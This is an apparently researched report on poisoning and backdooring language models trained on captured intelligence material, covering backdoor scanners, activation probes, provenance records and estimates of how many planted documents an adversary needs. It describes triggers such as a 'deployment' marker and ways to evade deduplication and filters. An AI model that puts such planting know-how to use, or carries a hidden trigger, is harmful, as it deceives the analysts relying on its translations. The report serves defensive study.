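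Later in 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner that needs neither the training data nor knowledge of the trigger. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize their poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner prompts a model with the formatting markers used in chats, which can make the model reproduce fragments of the poisoned text. It then searches these fragments for possible triggers and tests each one.

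A real trigger has detectable effects on the model's behavior. The model attends mostly to the trigger, and its choice of next words becomes much less varied. Many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, a behavior with more varied output. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

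Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss other kinds of backdoors and should be one part of a larger defense. A model that mistranslates one organization's name would write a different sentence each time, so it is one of the harder cases. Microsoft does not break down its results by poison count. A model that has seen fewer poisoned examples may have memorized less of their content, which would leave the scanner less evidence of the backdoor.

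Other methods have had partial success in identifying triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt opens with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. For a second model, triggered by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A service could use such clues to decide which subject to investigate, even without the exact trigger.

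Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behavior and only has to find what triggers it. They looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of techniques on a common benchmark and reports that some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

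A flag without an explanation still has some value, because the service can withdraw the model. But it doesn't identify which documents caused the problem, and a new model trained on the same files would probably learn the same behavior.

### Catching a backdoor in the act

A defender can also watch a model's activations for signs of an active backdoor. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of backdoored language models. Across backdoors, the best probe for each had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The signal usually appeared within the first five layers of the model.

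*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. Features inside these models separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers in both studies already had the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier work in which probes using general contrasting statements, with no examples of the trigger, scored above 0.99. If that works for translation, a service could flag a suspicious message without identifying the trigger in advance. Nobody appears to have tested this on a backdoor that alters one phrase in an otherwise accurate translation.

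The internal features might also help with removal. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off some of them suppressed the change of language. However, the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behavior, so switching those off might not disable the backdoor.

Attempts to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger have had mixed results. In earlier experiments, ordinary training on clean data weakened some backdoors but left others working. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study reviewed by Reese and colleagues, backdoors survived standard safety training. Some models trained on deliberately difficult prompts learned to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behavior instead of removing it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, training that disturbs the model's activations improved removal without the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that the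 methods tested in TrojAI could reduce the threat but could not guarantee that a model was clean.

### What a custody record can prove

Reese and colleagues advise organizations to combine several protections, including careful selection of data sources, checks on where a model came from and who has handled it, filters on models in use, ordinary cybersecurity, and continuous monitoring. They also warn that insiders with legitimate access can poison a dataset.

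Records of origin and integrity help against that insider. When soldiers hand in a seized phone, technicians can compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the contents, and compute it again just before training. If the two strings match, no dishonest translator, contractor or network intruder has changed the file in between.

Whoever writes a poisoned letter, however, finishes the attack before anyone seizes the letter. The hash will match at every step and the custody record will be flawless, because the letter is a genuine document from the group the service is studying. The record doesn't show whether the writer intended it for a colleague or for a model that might later be trained on it.

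A service collects captured files because they come from its adversaries, so it cannot use provenance as developers normally do, to favor trustworthy publishers. It can still use provenance records to limit the damage. If linguists find a suspicious document, the service can trace it to the phone or box it came from, remove everything from that source, and retrain the model. The records also show how many training documents each source supplied, which matters if an attack's success depends on that number.

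### The advantage of acting second

The defender has some advantages. The author of a captured document has to choose the words before knowing which model the service will use, how it will filter the text or whether it will train on that document at all. The service acts afterwards, so it can inspect the corpus and the model, change the learning rate, add verified translations of important phrases, and start again if something looks wrong. It can also combine methods. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed those from a single team, although the gains did not always carry over to new models. If an analyst notices a strange translation months later, influence scores could help trace it to particular training pairs.

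These advantages depend on the service having something it can recognize. The number lists that taught a model to answer in German contained no German, and poison with correct labels contains no error for a reviewer to find. In such cases, the attack is a pattern spread across many documents that each look harmless. The service could search for unusual patterns, but letters and messages from a real group are full of private phrases, nicknames and habits that look unusual to an outsider. A planted association between a name and a place may look the same as one that arose because the person lived there, and deleting every such association would remove much of what the service wanted the model to learn.

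## What the numbers imply for models trained on captured material

Any estimate of the risk to models trained on captured material is inferred from tests on web text, news articles and chatbot data. It holds only if enough planted documents reach the training set, the adversary writes the words that the model learns to produce, the behavior is no harder to learn than those researchers have implanted, and the behavior survives any later training. An adversary could meet these conditions much more easily in some collections than in others.

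### Two hypothetical collections

Suppose a service has two collections of captured text. It uses the first, 5,000 messages from seized phones and notebooks, each with an English translation, for fine-tuning. It uses the second, a billion tokens of raw intercepts, for continued pretraining.

Both sizes are invented, since services rarely publish such figures, but both are plausible. Xu and colleagues trained on 197,000 and 361,400 translated pairs from public talks and news commentary. A service making its own translations would usually have fewer. A linguist translating 50 messages a day would need 100 working days to produce 5,000. Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned some of their summarization models on only 2,000 examples. The billion tokens are far fewer than the 100 billion words that one of +972 Magazine's sources gave for Unit 8200's model.

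Now suppose that an adversary gets 250 documents into each collection, with the average length of the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments:

- 250 ÷ 5,000 = 5% of the translated pairs.
- 250 × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens, which is 0.042% of a billion.

The next table compares these shares with the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker could control. The last row shows a corpus closer in size to the one attributed to Unit 8200.

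| Collection | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 translated pairs | 5% | 5 |
| 1 billion tokens of intercepts | 0.042% | About 600 |
| 100 billion tokens of intercepts | 0.00042% | About 60,000 |

The fixed-count finding changes little for the small set. A few hundred bad pairs are a large share of 5,000, so nobody would have relied on dilution to protect it. The finding is even slightly reassuring, because five bad pairs, or 0.1% of the set, are fewer than nearly every attack in the experiments needed.

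The two ways of counting differ by a factor of about 2.4 at a billion tokens and 240 at 100 billion. The finding matters most for very large raw corpora, because dilution had seemed to be their main protection.

The 250 figure applies better to letters and reports than to text messages. A 30-token message is far shorter than the poisoned documents in the experiments, and an adversary would need 14,000 such messages to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents. If total length matters as well as the number of documents, 250 short messages might have much less effect than 250 long letters.

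### From planted documents to training examples

A service won't train on everything it captures. If one captured document in twenty enters the training set, about 12 of 250 planted documents would be included on average. An adversary who wanted 250 in the training set would have to plant 5,000. In general, the number to plant is the number needed divided by the chance that any one document is included.

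*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for comments on public web pages. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and simulated an attack by replacing real comments with planted ones in their own copies. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The text extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters then kept 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying these three rates gives a random page about a 0.13% chance of becoming a poisoned document, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 of them.

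The one-in-twenty rate for captured documents is an assumption, but it is close to the 5.5% that passed these filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so the filters did little to separate planted text from ordinary text. They screen for language and quality, and a competent writer can meet both requirements.

An average of 12 poisoned documents in training is compatible with very different outcomes. If the service selects each document independently, the number will usually fall between 6 and 19. But captured documents come in batches. If all 250 are on one phone and the service uses the files from one phone in twenty, the average is still about 12, but there is a 95% chance that none of them enters training and a 5% chance that they all do.

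Selection protects a raw corpus much less. A service that wants as much spoken dialect as possible, as the sources said Unit 8200 did, has reason to keep nearly every message. A planted message is then nearly as likely to enter training as it is to be intercepted.

### What twelve examples could do

The table compares 12 and 250 poisoned examples with the thresholds from the experiments. The last two columns are inferences that assume the adversary controls the same parts of each example as the experimenters did.

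| Implanted behavior | Measured result | About 12 examples | 250 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistranslates a phrase that has no honest examples | Success rose fastest from 2 to 16 pairs for one phrase and from 16 to 32 for another | Possible | Very likely |
| Complies with harmful requests | About 30 for an 80% success rate in Llama | Some of the time | Likely |
| Begins with a word of agreement | 20–50 | Unlikely to be reliable | Likely |
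| Answers in German after fine-tuning | 50–90 at the usual learning rate | Unlikely | Likely |
| Produces gibberish after pretraining | 100 failed and 250 worked | Very unlikely | Likely |
| Issues a hidden command after fine-tuning | None below 750 | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Mistranslates a phrase that has 6,356 honest examples | 512 pairs gave 0.9% and 4,096 gave 87.3% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

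Selection at one in twenty would therefore defeat most of these attacks, but 12 examples are not clearly safe. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives a rough idea of what happens below the threshold. For 12 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000:

attack success rate = 0.86 × 5,000^(−0.86^12) ≈ 21%

The same equation gives about 3% with 6 examples and about 53% with 19. Whether the attack has any visible effect could therefore depend on how many examples happen to be selected.

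The translation row may overstate the danger to a current model. Xu and colleagues trained their models for 30 passes over the data, so the models would have processed 12 pairs a total of 360 times. A service that fine-tunes a large language model for one to three passes would show it the same pairs a total of only 12 to 36 times.

### Raw intercepts

The pretraining experiments apply most directly to raw text, where the adversary writes every word of a planted message. The hypothetical billion tokens are also close to the roughly 630 million that Souly and colleagues used in each run that resumed Pythia's training.

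However, gibberish would be a poor choice for an adversary who wants to hide something, because an analyst who sees nonsense in place of a summary will probably open the original file. False information from the model about a person or an organization would be harder to notice, and Graf and colleagues tested a behavior of that kind. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short statements that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a sentence a higher probability when it favored the attacker's company than when it favored the rival.

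Graf and colleagues report the poison as a share of the training tokens. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so readers can also calculate the absolute amounts. The table gives the increase in preference for the attacker's company, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after chatbot training |
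| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects after pretraining, even though their shares of the training data differed tenfold. When poison made up 0.01% of the data, the larger model shifted almost twice as far as the smaller one. This agrees with the fixed-count finding and extends it to a behavior that an adversary might actually want. Model size and the amount of clean text rose together, so the comparison can't rule out that larger models learn more from each statement.

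Based on this pattern, 420,000 tokens of slanted text might shift a model's preference toward the attacker's company by around 11 points. Clean models chose that company 52% to 55% of the time, so the shifted model would tend to favor it but would still choose the rival in about a third of cases.

The most serious objection to applying these results to captured material is that later training may remove the implanted behavior. A service would usually follow continued pretraining with fine-tuning for translation or summarization. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, chatbot training on clean data removed most of the slant in larger models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept only 2 to 3 points of a shift that had been as large as 19. Removing the labels that marked each statement as a question or an answer made no real difference after pretraining, but chatbot training then removed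 almost all of the unlabeled text's effect in the two largest models.

Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with their hidden command. The behavior lasted longer when documents stated the rule in ordinary prose than when they showed it in conversations, and the largest model was the most vulnerable. The studies differed in behavior, model size and later training, so neither supports a firm prediction about captured letters. A service's own fine-tuning might also erase less than full chatbot training does, because 5,000 translations are little text and would rarely contradict the planted claim.

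The timing of continued pretraining helps the adversary. The model trains on captured text after the general text, so less clean text follows to weaken a backdoor than if the backdoor had come from a poisoned web page early in the original pretraining.

Telephone calls are a special case because software transcribes them first. Transcription software would probably replace an invented trigger word with the nearest word it knows, but a false claim in ordinary language should mostly survive transcription. Graf and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a language model rewrite poisoned text, as developers sometimes do to improve their data. Rewriting removed the gibberish strings that some backdoors depend on, but about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning.

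It is also unclear how an association learned from raw Arabic text would affect a translation into English. A model that associates a man with a certain village might insert the village into a summary, or might translate every sentence about him correctly. The published experiments measured the implanted behavior in the same kind of task as the poison, or a similar one.

### When linguists write the target side

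If the service's linguists wrote the English in the 5,000 pairs, the translation results do not apply directly, because a faithful translation gives the model no wrong answer to copy. The adversary's 250 messages would then work like the clean examples that protected common phrases.

Some risk remains because even an honest linguist can be mistaken. Armed groups give ordinary words special meanings, and translators add explanatory comments, as the Qatar procedures required. If the sender of a message has misled the linguist about a code word's meaning, the linguist will write the wrong explanation and the model will learn it. Intelligence services dealt with this kind of deception long before they had language models, but training would make its effects last longer, because the model could repeat the mistake when it interprets messages that the linguist never sees.

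The adversary could also try to teach a misleading association through a pattern across many accurate examples, as in correct-label poisoning. In the movie-review experiment, this took about ten times as many examples as false labels did, so 12 documents would almost certainly be too few, and 250 would probably be too few.

The 5% share in the small translated set is less alarming than it looks, because it refers to inputs the adversary wrote, while the dangerous thresholds in the translation experiments refer to pairs with corrupted outputs. If the linguists are careful, there might be no corrupted outputs.

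### Machine-made and found translations

The risk is higher when software supplies the translations, because nobody checks them. Suppose the service has an existing model translate the 5,000 messages and trains a new model on the results. The adversary still can't write the English directly but might exploit the first model's mistakes.

A common translation mistake is leaving out a word. Wang and colleagues gave two commercial translation systems from 2021 an English sentence containing an insult to Albert Einstein to translate into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations omitted the insult. Newer systems may drop fewer words. But if a translation model regularly drops a certain phrase from captured messages, a second model trained on its translations will probably learn to drop it too.

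Wang and colleagues planted sentences in the output language, but captured text is normally the input, so their success rates do not measure this risk. With captured text, the first model's mistakes would become part of the output the new model learns to produce, and could cause it to omit something rather than add an insult. No one has measured how many planted inputs this would take.

An experiment with image classifiers gives some indirect support for ranking machine-made answers as riskier than human ones. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning (2021)* studied systems that guess labels for unlabeled pictures and then train on their own guesses. The attack needed to control only 0.1% of the unlabeled pictures, while attacks with the same goal that kept every label correct needed 1% of a labeled set. Unlabeled sets are usually larger, so the difference in the number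 of poisoned pictures may be less than tenfold. It is also uncertain how far a result about pictures applies to translation.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues most closely match the case where the service finds ready-made pairs in the captured files, since the adversary may have written both halves. Collection software would accept many of these pairs. In their test with bilingual news pages, the software accepted 48% of medium-length poisoned pairs and 17% of long ones, compared with 56% and 24% of similar, correctly translated pairs. At the average rate of 35%, about 88 of 250 planted pairs would be accepted. That is well above the 16 to 32 at which the attacks on rare phrases began to work, although further selection that kept one pair in twenty would leave only about four.

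Few seized files contain translations into the service's language, which is the practical limit. A service that translates Arabic messages into English or Hebrew will find texts paired with translations mainly in manuals, propaganda and messages to foreigners. If these pairs are scarce, a handful of planted ones could also make up much of what the service has.

### Rare names, scarce languages and retraining

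The rare names and code words that make captured text useful are also the most vulnerable to poisoning, because there are few genuine examples to offset the poisoned ones. A local commander's nickname may occur in only three captured messages. Even a few examples from independent sources would help, but for a private code word the service may have no source except the people who might be misleading it.

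The problem is worse in languages with little available text. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers short of text will use whatever they can get, including text of dubious origin, and Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text. Neither study tested this on a language where text is truly scarce. A service working in such a language could also lack a clean collection in the same dialect to compare with suspicious documents.

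The effect of repeated retraining depends on whether the service reuses old material. If 12 poisoned examples enter the archive each year and the service retrains on the entire archive, the training data will include 60 after five years, enough to implant several of the behaviors in the table. If the service only fine-tunes the existing model on each year's new material, the effect of older poisoned examples will tend to fade.

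Each retraining also gives an attack another chance to succeed, because the same data can implant a strong backdoor with one random seed and a weak one with another. If an attack near the threshold had a 20% chance of working in any one run, and the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of five models learned the backdoor would be about 67%. A clean test result for last year's model is therefore weak evidence that this year's model is clean, even if no new poison has been added to the data.

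### Duplicates, readers and an author working blind

Removing duplicates would stop the simplest version of the attack. If an adversary puts the same leaflet on 250 phones, a service that deletes exact copies will train on it only once. Duplicate removal did not reduce the number of planted comments that survived in tests by Graf and colleagues, but each of those comments was part of a different web page. An adversary who wrote 250 different letters would also get past a check for exact copies, and chatbots have made it easy to write that many.

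Human reading protects the small collection far better than the large one. At 250 words a minute, one person can read all 5,000 messages in about 17 hours if they average 50 words each, while a billion tokens would take roughly 25 years of full-time work. Even in the small collection, if 12 messages were planted, the reader would find only one in about every 400 messages. The reader would notice gibberish but could easily miss a plausible letter with one false claim.

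Mixing sources helps only if it reduces the number of documents from each source, since adding clean news to the intercepts would lower the proportion of poisoned documents but not their number. A limit of ten training documents per phone would cap that number at ten if the adversary had prepared only one phone. The limit would also discard clean text, which a service with little material in a dialect may be reluctant to lose.

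The adversary's greatest handicap is probably the lack of feedback. The translation attacks showed that not knowing the model is a fairly small obstacle, but whoever wrote a seized letter may never learn whether the service trained on it. The web attacker imagined by Graf and colleagues can test planted text with published filtering tools and question the finished chatbot, but an adversary targeting a model on a closed military network can do neither.

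An author who cannot check the result has to plant many more documents than the experiments required, which raises the chance that a linguist will notice the pattern. The extra documents also create a risk that web attackers do not face. Captured documents are often working documents, so the group's own members may read a false order or a misleading list of names and act on it.

### The search for real cases

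A search of research preprints from 2025 onward found no report of a model poisoned through captured material. The search used one query and did not cover news reports or government records, so it could easily have missed a case. +972 Magazine's account of the Unit 8200 model does not mention poisoning either.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the attack has never happened. A service with a backdoored model might never discover the backdoor, and one that did would have good reason to keep it secret. Outsiders have no way to check a collection of seized files.
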